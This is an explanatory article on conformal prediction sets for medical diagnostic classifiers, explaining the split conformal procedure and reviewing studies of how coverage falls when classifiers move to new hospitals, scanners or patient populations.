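# Prediction sets and abstention for diagnostic classifiers used at new hospitals and on new devices

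## How a classifier's output becomes a prediction set

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes data about a patient, such as a photograph of a mole or a slice of an MRI scan, and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Most classifiers report only the most probable diagnosis. Developers can add two safeguards. The classifier can return a *prediction set*, a list of diagnoses built to contain the true one at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. It can also *abstain*, giving no diagnosis and passing the case to a person. Developers tune both safeguards on labelled cases from particular hospitals and machines. Elsewhere, the patients, scanners, record-keeping and frequency of each disease differ, so prediction sets can contain the true diagnosis less often than the chosen rate without any visible sign.

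### Why the probabilities are not enough

Most image classifiers are neural networks. The last layer computes one raw number per diagnosis, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into positive values that add up to one, as probabilities do. A higher value usually means a better chance of being right, but the formula doesn't ensure that the values match observed frequencies. A network can output 0.9 for melanoma on a hundred lesions of which only sixty are melanomas. Statisticians call probabilities *calibrated* when they match the observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the answers given a probability of 0.9 are right.

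*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the mismatch between stated probability and accuracy grew even as networks made fewer classification errors. The mismatch persists in current systems. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) put 1,373 examination-style medical questions to GPT-6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, and asked for a probability with each answer. The mean stated probability was 0.973, but only 82.7% of the answers were right. Answers with a stated probability between 0.8 and 0.9 were right only 41.1% of the time, though fewer than a hundred answers fell in that band. GPT-6 Sol writes its probabilities as text when prompted, but that format can't explain the same pattern in Jev, the other model in the comparison, which computes its probabilities directly and which its developer trained to match observed frequencies. Jev's mean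 probability also exceeded its accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 5.8 to 13.6 percentage points.

Developers can correct probabilities after training. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by one constant fitted on held-out cases. It helps some classifiers more than others. Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, compared large pre-trained image networks on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Networks with worse probabilities before the correction generally still had worse ones after it. Even a good correction does not guarantee any particular error rate on the next patients.

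Inaccurate probabilities can, however, still rank cases well. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) trained two networks on 917 images of cervical cells and averaged their outputs. Averaging made the confidences less accurate: the typical gap between confidence and the share of right answers was 0.034, against 0.025 for the better single network. But the averaged classifier's mistakes fell much further down its confidence ranking: counting from the most confident case, its first error came after 72.8% of the cases, against 18.3% for the single network. Prediction sets need only a sensible ordering from the classifier, because they take the error rate from labelled cases.

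### The procedure, step by step

The standard method is *split conformal prediction*. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the general theory in a 2005 book, and the steps below follow *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021). The developer starts with a trained classifier, leaves it unchanged, and picks α, the share of patients whose prediction set may miss the true diagnosis. *Coverage* is the share of patients whose prediction set contains the true diagnosis, and the *target coverage* is 1 − α.

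1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the *calibration set*.
2. Give each calibration case a *nonconformity score*, a number that measures how badly a diagnosis fits the classifier's output. The simplest choice is one minus the probability of the true diagnosis. A score near 0 means the classifier was confident and right, and a score near 1 means it had all but ruled out the truth.
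3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the *threshold*.
4. For a new patient, score every diagnosis on the list in the same way and return all those at or below the threshold.

With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is the second largest. If that score is 0.80, a diagnosis enters the set when one minus its probability is at most 0.80, so its probability must be at least 0.20. If the classifier then gives a patient's mole probabilities of 0.55 for naevus (an ordinary mole), 0.30 for melanoma and 0.15 for benign keratosis, the scores are 0.45, 0.70 and 0.85, and the prediction set is {naevus, melanoma}.

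It is fine that the two probabilities in that set add up to only 0.85, because the 90% comes from the 19 earlier patients, not from the sum of the classifier's probabilities. For all but one of those patients, the classifier gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.20 or more.

The procedure uses only the classifier's outputs, so a hospital can apply it to software whose inner workings it cannot see. In *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography*, Lu, Chang and colleagues (2022) call this an advantage over correction methods that need access to the model, which makers of commercial devices may not grant. They used the same score, one minus the probability, to sort mammograms into four density categories.

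The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few calibration cases. With eight cases and α = 0.1, k = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score. The rule then sets the threshold to infinity and returns every diagnosis on the list for every patient. These sets certainly include the true diagnosis but are useless. A 90% target needs at least nine cases for a finite threshold.

### Why ranking gives a guarantee

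If the new patient's true diagnosis were known, it would have a nonconformity score too, making 20 scores in all. If the new patient is drawn from the same stream as the 19 calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1st (smallest) to 20th (largest). The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when the new score is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18 in 20, or 90%.

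In general the chance is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because the formula for k rounds up. Angelopoulos and Bates also show that if no two scores tie, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so with a large calibration set it is at most slightly above 1 − α. The argument does not require knowing the new patient's diagnosis, because the procedure tests every candidate diagnosis, including the true one.

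The ranking argument depends on *exchangeability*. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines the calibration cases and the new case as exchangeable if changing their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If someone shuffled the 20 records, no statistical feature would reveal which was the new one. Independent draws from a single population satisfy this assumption, as do some weaker arrangements. Training cases do not, because the network has already adjusted to them and their scores run too low, so step 1 requires fresh cases. Patients from another hospital may not satisfy it either, and then the ranking argument no longer applies.

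The argument assumes nothing about the quality of the classifier. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely poorly and the sample is small. But a bad classifier produces larger sets. If the scores were random noise, the method would return a random selection of diagnoses, just large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time. Coverage alone is therefore no evidence of a good classifier, and a claim of "90% coverage" means little without the average number of labels per set.

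A second catch is that the 90% is an average over repeated use of the whole procedure, with a new calibration set each time, because the ranking argument treats the calibration cases as random too. A hospital calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of long-run coverage from one fixed calibration set. For n = 19 and α = 0.1, it is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.90 but leaves about an 8% chance that the hospital's threshold has real coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, and they recommend about that many for most purposes.

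### Sets with one label, several or none

At the threshold above, a patient whose probabilities are 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 gets a *singleton*, a set with one diagnosis. The patient with the ambiguous mole gets a set with two. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, give an example with three diagnoses: basal cell carcinoma at 0.51, squamous cell carcinoma at 0.27 and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, at 0.13. They compare such a set to a differential diagnosis, the list of candidate conditions that doctors routinely draw up.

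The extra labels in a prediction set can include the correct diagnosis, but they can also be unlikely ones. In an oral-lesion example from *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), the classifier gave 0.61 to a potentially malignant disorder and 0.31 to cancer. The patient had cancer, which the classifier's top guess missed but the prediction set included. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels that several experts had given to the same cell images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too.

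Empty sets are a side effect of the simple score. A classifier with seven diagnoses might spread its probability thinly over an unusual lesion, giving the likeliest diagnosis only 0.19. No diagnosis reaches the 0.20 needed to enter the set, so the set is empty. An accurate classifier can also produce empty sets. If its scores on the calibration cases are mostly tiny, the threshold may drop to 0.15, and a diagnosis then needs a probability of at least 0.85 to enter. A patient with 0.70 for one disease and 0.30 for the other would get an empty set. An empty set always misses the true diagnosis, so it counts toward the 10% of misses the method allows.

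*Adaptive prediction sets* use a different score. The score of a diagnosis is its probability plus the probabilities of all the diagnoses ranked above it. For the mole patient, naevus scores 0.55, melanoma 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85, and keratosis 1.00. The developer uses this score to compute a new threshold from the calibration cases. For a new patient, the developer adds diagnoses to the set, from most to least probable, until the total probability reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, the mole patient's set includes all three diagnoses, because naevus and melanoma together reach only 0.85. The set is never empty, because the most probable diagnosis is always included.

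Adaptive sets are meant to treat easy and hard cases more fairly. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive sets are larger, sometimes too large to be informative. In *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, Cina, Monzon and colleagues (2026) graded narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI scans into four levels of severity. The average adaptive set held 2.47 of the four grades at an 80% coverage target and 3.51 at a 95% target, which excludes almost nothing.

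### The guarantee is an average over patients

The coverage discussed so far is an average over all patients, so it can reach its target even if the sets fail for an entire group. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B. The sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, but overall coverage still meets the 90% target.

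Real classifiers show milder versions of the same problem, and the group with low coverage is often the one with the dangerous disease. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained five networks on HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven classes, and calibrated adaptive prediction sets on 500 images, repeating the draw ten times for each network. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for naevi and below it for all six other classes, including melanoma, which is the reverse of what a clinic would want.

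The same threshold applies to every diagnosis, and most of the scores used to set it come from the most common one. Networks tend to be confident about diagnoses they have seen often, so naevi get low scores that easily fall below the threshold, and the misses it allows are concentrated in the other classes. Suppose a clinic sees 100 lesions, 80 of them naevi. If the prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 76 of the naevi (95%) and 14 of the other 20 lesions (70%), overall coverage is exactly 90%, even though the sets omit the correct diagnosis for 6 of those 20 lesions.

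Some measured gaps are wider than that. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated a seven-class classifier on 3,790 skin images, using the simple score and an 80% target. Overall coverage was 80.73%, but it was 53.59% for melanoma, 50.00% for squamous cell carcinoma, the rarest class, and 92.48% for the large "other or unknown" class. A bigger calibration set would not close these gaps, because the threshold already meets the overall target. A second network in the same study covered 77.40% of melanomas, but its overall coverage was 89.90%. Chance can hardly explain an overshoot of almost ten points with that many calibration images, so the calibration and test images for that network may not have been fully comparable. In the study's oral-lesion data, overall coverage was 84.00% and coverage of cancers was 44.12%. There were only 34 cancer images, but a true rate of 80% would still be very unlikely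 to produce a figure that low.

In the spinal MRI study of 1,689 disc levels from 340 patients, overall coverage matched its target, but at an 85% target, coverage for moderate narrowing was about 71% with the simple score and 69% with adaptive sets. Rarity does not fully explain this shortfall, because moderate cases made up 18% of the data and normal ones only 16%. Moderate narrowing sits between mild and severe, and a classifier that confuses neighbouring grades will probably do worst in the middle. The adaptive score did not reduce the shortfall, and it did not prevent the skin-lesion result either.

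Coverage can differ between classes even when there are only two. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports that the standard method, with a 90% target, had coverage of 0.900 overall but 0.842 in one class and 0.920 in the other. Uneven coverage also occurs outside medicine. In a test on everyday images, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) found 99.2% coverage for pictures of flamingos.

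A hospital can achieve coverage for each class by calibrating on that class separately, for example on a collection of melanomas. But no method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about how the data are distributed. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews the proofs. The ranking argument can't provide this guarantee because it would need other patients with the same photograph to rank the new one against, and the calibration set has none.

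## Why coverage changes at a new hospital or on a new scanner

The ranking argument no longer applies at a new hospital. A prediction set still contains the true diagnosis exactly when the nonconformity score of that diagnosis, called the *true-label score*, is at or below the threshold. Coverage at the new hospital is therefore the share of its patients whose true-label scores are at or below the old threshold.

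Let q be the threshold from the source site, and let H(t) be the share of new-site patients whose true-label score is at most t. Coverage at the new site is then H(q). *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) and *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) both base their analyses on this expression.

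Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and 900 of every 1,000 patients at the source site have true-label scores at or below it, so coverage is 90%. At the new site the photographs are blurrier, so the classifier tends to give the true diagnosis a lower probability, and the scores rise. If only 780 of every 1,000 patients there have scores at or below 0.80, coverage is 78%. At a site with clearer photographs, coverage might be 96%.

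*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that any difference between two sites affects coverage only through these scores. Some differences therefore leave coverage unchanged. For example, patients who would have scored 0.2 at the old site may score 0.5 at the new one, which is still below 0.80. You et al. prove that if the share of patients at or below any given score differs by at most δ between the two sites, expected coverage is within δ of the target, apart from small terms for sample size and tied scores. A hospital can't calculate δ or H(q) without its own patients' true diagnoses, so it will not notice a change in coverage until someone collects them.

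### What each error costs

When coverage falls below its target, more patients get a prediction set that omits their disease. At 78% coverage, 220 of 1,000 sets omit the true diagnosis, instead of the 100 that the hospital accepted when it chose a 90% target. A doctor who uses the set to rule out diseases will sometimes rule out the one the patient has.

Over-coverage makes the lists longer than necessary. Suppose the old threshold is 0.80, but the new site's cases are so easy that 90% of the true-label scores are at or below 0.55. A threshold of 0.55 would then be enough for 90% coverage, and a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.45, instead of 0.20, to enter the set. The patient with the ambiguous mole (naevus 0.55, melanoma 0.30) would get {naevus} with the lower threshold but gets {naevus, melanoma} with the old one. Across a clinic, these extra labels lead to more biopsies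 and referrals.

### A different mix of patients

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies differences between datasets by what has changed: the patients, the frequency of the disease, how the disease appears in the body, the equipment, or the labels. Changes in the patients include age, sex, diet and genetics.

Overall coverage is an average of the coverage in each patient group, weighted by the group's share of patients. Suppose the sets cover 95% of patients under 60 and 80% of older patients, many of whom have other illnesses. If two thirds of the source site's patients are under 60, overall coverage there is 90%. If only one third are under 60 at the new site, coverage falls to 85%, though no individual patient has become harder to diagnose. If the sets covered both age groups equally well, a change in the age mix would not affect overall coverage.

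Castro and colleagues consider a change in the mix of patients relatively benign, because a model that has correctly learned the chance of disease given the image stays valid. But the threshold depends on how many easy and hard patients the calibration set contained, so even a good classifier can miss its target coverage at a new site. The classifier may also be wrong about kinds of patients missing from its training data. Heart failure, for example, can fill the lungs with fluid that looks like pneumonia on an X-ray. A classifier that has seen few such patients may give "no pneumonia" such a low probability that the prediction set leaves it out when it is the right answer. This would happen more often at a heart centre.

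Cases at a new site can also be easier. Castro and colleagues note that doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a collection with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses leaves out the plainly harmless moles. A threshold set on such a collection would probably be too high for a clinic that screens everyone, so the prediction sets would be too large.

Moving a classifier to a new hospital or scanner usually changes several things at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compared skin images from clinics in the United States with images from Australia and New Zealand, and the two collections differed in population, disease frequency, season and camera technology.

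### More or less of the disease

Prevalence shift means that a disease becomes more or less common while each disease looks the same as before. With two possible answers, healthy and diseased, overall coverage is

C = (1 − π) × C₀ + π × C₁,

where π is the share of patients with the disease, C₀ is coverage among healthy patients and C₁ is coverage among diseased ones. Take C₀ = 0.93 and C₁ = 0.70. At 10% prevalence, coverage is 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.907, so the 90% target seems safe.

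| Prevalence | Overall coverage | Diseased patients per 1,000 | Diseased patients whose set omits the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.925 | 20 | 6 |
| 10% | 0.907 | 100 | 30 |
| 40% | 0.838 | 400 | 120 |

Coverage drops below 90% once prevalence passes 13%, even though the images, the classifier and the threshold are unchanged. At 2% prevalence, average coverage is above 90%, but the prediction sets omit the disease for three in ten of the people who have it.

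The size of the effect depends on the gap between C₀ and C₁, which varies between classifiers that rank patients equally well. You et al. predicted deaths in intensive care from the first-day records of 106,488 patients at 82 American hospitals, and measured coverage at hospitals that had supplied neither training nor calibration data. Their boosted-tree model, which combines many small decision trees, covered 97.1% of survivors and 15.5% of patients who died, for an overall coverage of 89.5%. Their logistic regression covered 89.7% of survivors and 88.8% of patients who died. At a hospital where 20% of patients die, the same class coverages would give an overall coverage of about 81% for the trees and almost 90% for the regression.

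The two models were almost equally good at telling who would die, so accuracy tests would not reveal the difference. It seems to come from the scale of the probabilities, because the researchers had given deaths extra weight in training the regression but not the trees. When they multiplied the trees' predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated, using separate thresholds for patients with and without a chosen test, coverage of deaths rose from 16.1% to 59.3%, while overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%. Prevalence can also vary widely within a hospital. In the same study, mortality ranged from 3.6% to 17.4% across six intensive care units at one hospital.

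Overall coverage of 90% guarantees little about C₁, the coverage among diseased patients. C₁ is lowest when every miss falls on a diseased patient, so C₁ ≥ 1 − α/π, and the lower bound is zero if the disease is rarer than α. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 123 lung-cancer patients, of whom 22.8% died within two years, so the lower bound on coverage among those who died was 56.1% at a 90% target. After a correction for the local death rate, one of the models had 91.0% coverage overall and 61.0% among the patients who died. The calibration patients came from the same cohort, so this low coverage occurred even without a shift between calibration and use.

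### A new scanner

Acquisition shift changes how the same body appears in an image. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on brain scans from a powerful 3-tesla research MRI machine and then used on scans from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. Here the scores themselves change, because the same patient would get a different image and so different probabilities.

The scores can move in either direction, but blurred or noisy images tend to raise them, and the size of the prediction sets may not reveal the change. Siahkali and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, using thresholds computed from clean pictures with an 80% coverage target. As they added more noise and changed the pictures' appearance, coverage fell to 72%, then 37%, then 24%, and the average set shrank from 0.73 digits to 0.41 because more sets were empty. A threshold computed from the noisiest pictures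 restored 80% coverage, but the average set then contained 5.5 of the ten digits. On a task with 100 kinds of objects, the sets grew slightly as coverage fell, so neither larger nor smaller sets are a dependable warning.

Researchers disagree on how to classify a scanner change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, treat it as covariate shift, in which the chance of disease given the image stays the same. Siahkali and colleagues argue, in effect, that this chance may change when the appearance of each class changes. For example, a shade of grey that usually means tumour on one scanner may be normal tissue on another. The disagreement matters because methods that reweight old cases to resemble new ones assume that the chance is unchanged.

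A scanner change can also look like a change in prevalence. If a classifier predicts pneumonia more often than before, pneumonia may be more common, or the new machine may produce hazier images. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for prevalence when the images have changed can make the probabilities much worse.

### Different labelling habits

Two hospitals can give the same image different diagnoses. Castro and colleagues mention centres that use slightly different grading scales, and senior radiologists labelling at one centre while trainees label at another. The classifier's output for the image is the same at both hospitals, but the true label's score changes because a different label counts as true.

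Suppose a classifier gives a spinal scan probabilities of 0.10 for mild narrowing, 0.75 for moderate and 0.15 for severe. Each label's score is one minus its probability, and the prediction set includes labels that score no more than 0.80, so the set is {moderate}. If the local radiologist calls the scan moderate, that label's score is 0.25 and the set contains it. If the new hospital's radiologists use a lower cutoff for severe narrowing and call the scan severe, that label's score is 0.85 and the set misses it. Such disagreements lower coverage, although it is unclear whether the classifier or the new hospital is wrong.

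*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) puts changes in diagnostic criteria, guidelines and outcome definitions in the same category, which it calls the most severe form of shift. Castro and colleagues see no clear statistical solution, since the new convention can't be inferred from the images. Someone may have to relabel some cases.

### Tests that nobody ordered

Classifiers that use health records depend on which tests doctors order. Doctors often request a blood lactate measurement when they suspect sepsis, so a missing value can suggest that the patient looked well. At a hospital that measures lactate in everyone, a missing value no longer carries this information. Hospitals can differ both in the share of patients without a given test and in the classifier's errors among those patients, and You et al. distinguish these two changes. If the scores have the same distribution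 with and without the test, a change in the ordering rate alone doesn't affect coverage.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports an extreme drop in coverage. Eniolade trained five classifiers for chronic kidney disease on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, where 62.5% of the 400 patients had the disease, and applied them to 97 patients in Boston, 23.7% of whom had it. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, including several urine findings, appetite and swelling of the feet, so Eniolade filled each gap with the typical value from the Indian training data. The target coverage was 90%, but coverage fell from 80–98% in Vellore to 21–25% in Boston.

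Most of the resulting sets looked decisive. For three of the five classifiers, at least 93% of the Boston sets contained a single label. The logistic regression returned one label for every patient and had a coverage of 23.7%, which is exactly the share of patients with kidney disease and the coverage a program would get by calling everyone diseased. The causes can't be separated, because prevalence, missing inputs and the type of hospital all changed at once. The labels may have changed too, because Eniolade defined the disease in Boston by an estimated kidney filtration rate below 60, which a temporary kidney injury can also produce. With only 97 patients, the experiment is more a stress test than an estimate of what usually happens.

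### The lymph-node experiment

Mehrtens and colleagues separated the causes more clearly. They used CAMELYON17, a collection of lymph-node slides that pathologists check for spread of breast cancer. It has 50 slides with marked tumour regions from five medical centres. They cut the slides into patches of 256 by 256 pixels and trained five networks on patches from centres 1, 3 and 5 to tell tumour from normal tissue. Accuracy on new patches from those centres was 97.56%.

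They then calibrated adaptive prediction sets in the same way as for the skin-lesion images, this time on 1,000 patches. These sets always include the most probable class, so coverage can't be lower than accuracy, and the plotted curves run from each condition's accuracy up to 100%. Mehrtens and colleagues compared four conditions:

- On test patches from the training centres, coverage matched the target.
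- On patches from centres 2 and 4, which had supplied no training or calibration data, the sets missed the target.
- On an artificial test set, drawn from the familiar centres but with tumour and normal patches in different proportions, the sets missed it again.
- After recalibration with 1,000 patches from the new centres, coverage matched the target again.

The artificial test set applies the prevalence arithmetic to real images. Its patches came from familiar laboratories, and only the class proportions were new. If a hospital knows its own disease frequencies, for example from past records, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend resampling or weighting the calibration set to match them.

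The recalibration result is encouraging, but the test setup was favourable. The fifty slides came from five centres, about ten from each, so the patches used for recalibration and the patches used to check it probably came from the same twenty or so slides. Patches from one slide share a stain, a scanner and a patient. A hospital that recalibrates on this month's slides and reads next month's would face more variation than this test included. The researchers also reported these results as curves, without stating the size of the shortfall at the new centres.

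### A good score is no protection

The nonconformity score compares a diagnosis only with the classifier's own output, so it does not measure how unusual a new patient is. Some papers on medical uses of conformal prediction say that it does. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post on a statistics blog, lists this among four common misconceptions. If a new camera makes a melanoma look like an ordinary mole and the classifier gives naevus 0.97, naevus gets a score of 0.03, which counts as a very good fit. The prediction set is then {naevus}, because the calculation includes no check for whether the camera is new.

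A more elaborate score doesn't prevent coverage from falling when the data change. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used adaptive prediction sets with a 90% target on eight business tasks from one supply-chain database, training on records from before the COVID-19 pandemic and testing on records from after July 2020. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. In the worst tasks, the classifiers became more confident as they went wrong. Three standard tests for shift flagged all eight tasks, so detecting a shift did not indicate how much coverage had been lost. The data are not clinical, but adaptive prediction sets are calculated the same way for diagnostic classifiers.

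Other adjustments to the score don't change the prediction sets. You et al. prove that this is the case whenever the developer rescales all the scores without changing their order and recomputes the threshold. With two diagnoses and the simple score, temperature scaling is such a rescaling. It can make the probabilities better calibrated, but the sets will miss the correct diagnosis at a new site exactly as often as before.

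A better classifier can still help if its scores change less from site to site. Jessica also warns against dismissing all conformal methods just because the simplest one fails under shift. Other versions target coverage for each class or group, or under particular kinds of shift, but they need assumptions of their own. Even the least demanding method Jessica cites requires the user to choose in advance the family of shifts it should withstand.

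## Measured coverage on new scanners and in new patient populations

To measure how much coverage a classifier loses when it moves to a new site, researchers need a threshold that stays fixed, patients from a site that supplied no training or calibration data, and a trusted diagnosis for each patient. Many papers that report good coverage on outside data adjust the threshold. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, for example, the researchers recomputed the threshold from 1,000 of the 2,000 images in an outside blood-cell collection, then measured 90.2% coverage on the other 1,000, against a 90% target. This result does not show how the old threshold would have performed.

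### The same slides on two scanners

The best-controlled test comes from prostate pathology. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) studied a system that looks for cancer in biopsies. Two groups of thirty neural networks score small patches of each slide, and a boosted-tree model combines the patch scores into a probability of cancer. The researchers had 7,788 digitized biopsies from 1,192 men in a Stockholm screening trial and kept 837 of the biopsies for calibration. They calibrated benign and cancerous biopsies separately, so each class had its own threshold.

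The first test was easy because its 794 biopsies, from 123 other men in the trial, were prepared in the same laboratory and scanned on the same machines. The target coverage was 99.9%, which requires at least 999 calibration cases per class under the standard formula. One prediction set omitted the right answer, about as expected at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. For 175 biopsies (22%), the set contained both "benign" and "cancer", which rules nothing out, so these cases would go to a pathologist. When the system had to give one answer for every biopsy, it made 14 errors.

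The trial used two makes of scanner, Aperio and Hamamatsu, and 449 slides were scanned on both. Olsson and colleagues retrained the system on 2,152 Aperio images only, then tested it on the Hamamatsu images of those 449 slides. The tissue, stain and diagnosis were identical, so only the scanner could affect the results. The observed error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every setting. When the training and test images came from the same make of scanner, the error rates on these slides did not differ significantly from the tolerated rates.

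The researchers also tested the original system on 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital, which came from a different laboratory and scanner, and on 1,220 slides from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway. The prediction sets did not maintain their intended error rates on either group of slides. Differences in grading between pathologists can't explain the Karolinska result, because Lars Egevad graded both those slides and the training slides. Local pathologists graded the Stavanger slides, so such differences may have contributed to the result there.

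The share of cancers also differed, at 45% in the easy test, 67% at Karolinska and 29% at Stavanger. But if each class meets the target separately, any mixture of the two also meets it. The failures must therefore come from changes within the classes, such as the look of the images or the kinds of cancer. The paper plots observed against tolerated error for the external results, which makes it hard to say how many points of coverage a hospital would lose at a 90% or 95% target.

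### Whether the failure shows without diagnoses

Olsson and colleagues also estimated how many slides a hospital would need to notice the problem. They drew random samples of increasing size from the outside slides and tested each sample against the calibration set. Detection took 49 slides for the new scanner, 10 for Karolinska and 12 for Stavanger.

They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution curves of a quantity in two groups. When a sample of n slides is compared with a much larger calibration set, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 0.19 for 49 slides, 0.39 for 12 and 0.43 for 10. Small samples were enough because the differences were very large. Detecting a gap of 0.05, which could mean a fall in coverage from 90% to 85%, would take at least 740 slides.

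The paper doesn't say exactly what the curves represent, so it is unclear whether a hospital needs the true diagnoses to run this test. It describes a comparison of "the predictions" in the two groups. If that means the classifier's output alone, the test needs no diagnoses, but a harmless change in the share of cancers would also affect the result. If it means the score of the true diagnosis, someone has to read every slide first.

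One result suggests that the researchers used diagnoses in their test. Of the 449 slides scanned twice, 80% contained cancer, compared with 44% of the main calibration set. A comparison of raw outputs should have detected a difference that large even with the scanner unchanged, but the test found no difference. This is not conclusive, because the slides used to calibrate the single-scanner versions may have had a higher proportion of cancer than the main set. The plots of observed error certainly required diagnoses. A hospital that wants to copy the procedure should plan to have a pathologist read the first few dozen slides.

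### Flagging strange tissue and keeping the error rate

The same study's results look much more reassuring for 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue that seldom or never appeared in the system's training data. Some were harmless changes that resemble cancer, and others were unusual cancers. When forced to give one answer per biopsy, the system made 44 errors (25%). With prediction sets at the 99.9% target, it made 3 (2%), and 143 biopsies (80%) got both labels and so went to review. The system flags each biopsy individually, without needing a diagnosis from anyone.

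The prediction sets exceeded their tolerated error rate here too, missing the correct label for 3 of 179 biopsies, about 17 times the tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000. Misses were few mainly because most sets listed both possible labels. Of the 36 biopsies that got a single label, 3 (8%) got the wrong one, compared with 1 in 619 in the easy test.

Apart from the flag, the system did not help classify the 108 harmless look-alikes. The prediction set contained both labels for 106 of them and only "cancer" for the other two, both from Cowper's glands (small glands below the prostate).

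Prediction sets can flag difficult cases and still exceed the tolerated error rate. Unusual tissue often pushed the probabilities towards the middle, where both labels pass their thresholds and the case goes to a person. A new scanner alters every slide, including the ordinary ones. On the Hamamatsu images, the sets excluded the correct label too often at every tolerated error rate, so the two-label sets can't have caught enough of the affected slides. A pathologist who saw one of the wrong sets would have had no reason to doubt it.

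### Retinal photographs from a second clinic

The more recent *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) gives exact figures for the loss. The researchers trained networks on images from APTOS, a collection from an Indian eye hospital, to sort photographs of the retina into five grades, from 0 (no disease) through 3 (severe) to 4 (proliferative, the most advanced). They calibrated on 366 APTOS images and tested on another 366, then applied the same thresholds to 455 photographs from IDRiD, a collection from another Indian clinic.

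They compared several scores, including the simple score, adaptive prediction sets and an ordinal score. The ordinal method starts from the most probable grade and adds whichever neighbouring grade is more probable, so a set can be {2, 3} but never {1, 3}. The table gives their average results over five training runs at a 90% coverage target.

| Network and score | Coverage on APTOS | Coverage on IDRiD | Coverage of severe disease on IDRiD | Average set size, APTOS to IDRiD |
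|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, simple | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.20 to 1.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0, adaptive | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.36 to 1.65 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ordinal | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.51 to 1.87 |
| ResNet-50, simple | 91.7% | 68.4% | 45.2% | 1.33 to 1.66 |
| ResNet-50, adaptive | 95.4% | 81.4% | 63.6% | 1.66 to 2.34 |
| ResNet-50, ordinal | 95.8% | 85.8% | 88.3% | 1.77 to 2.47 |

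Every combination met the coverage target at the home clinic and missed it at the second clinic, by between 4 and 24 points. The prediction sets were larger at the second clinic, so the classifiers' outputs reflected some of the extra difficulty, but the sets did not grow nearly enough to meet the target.

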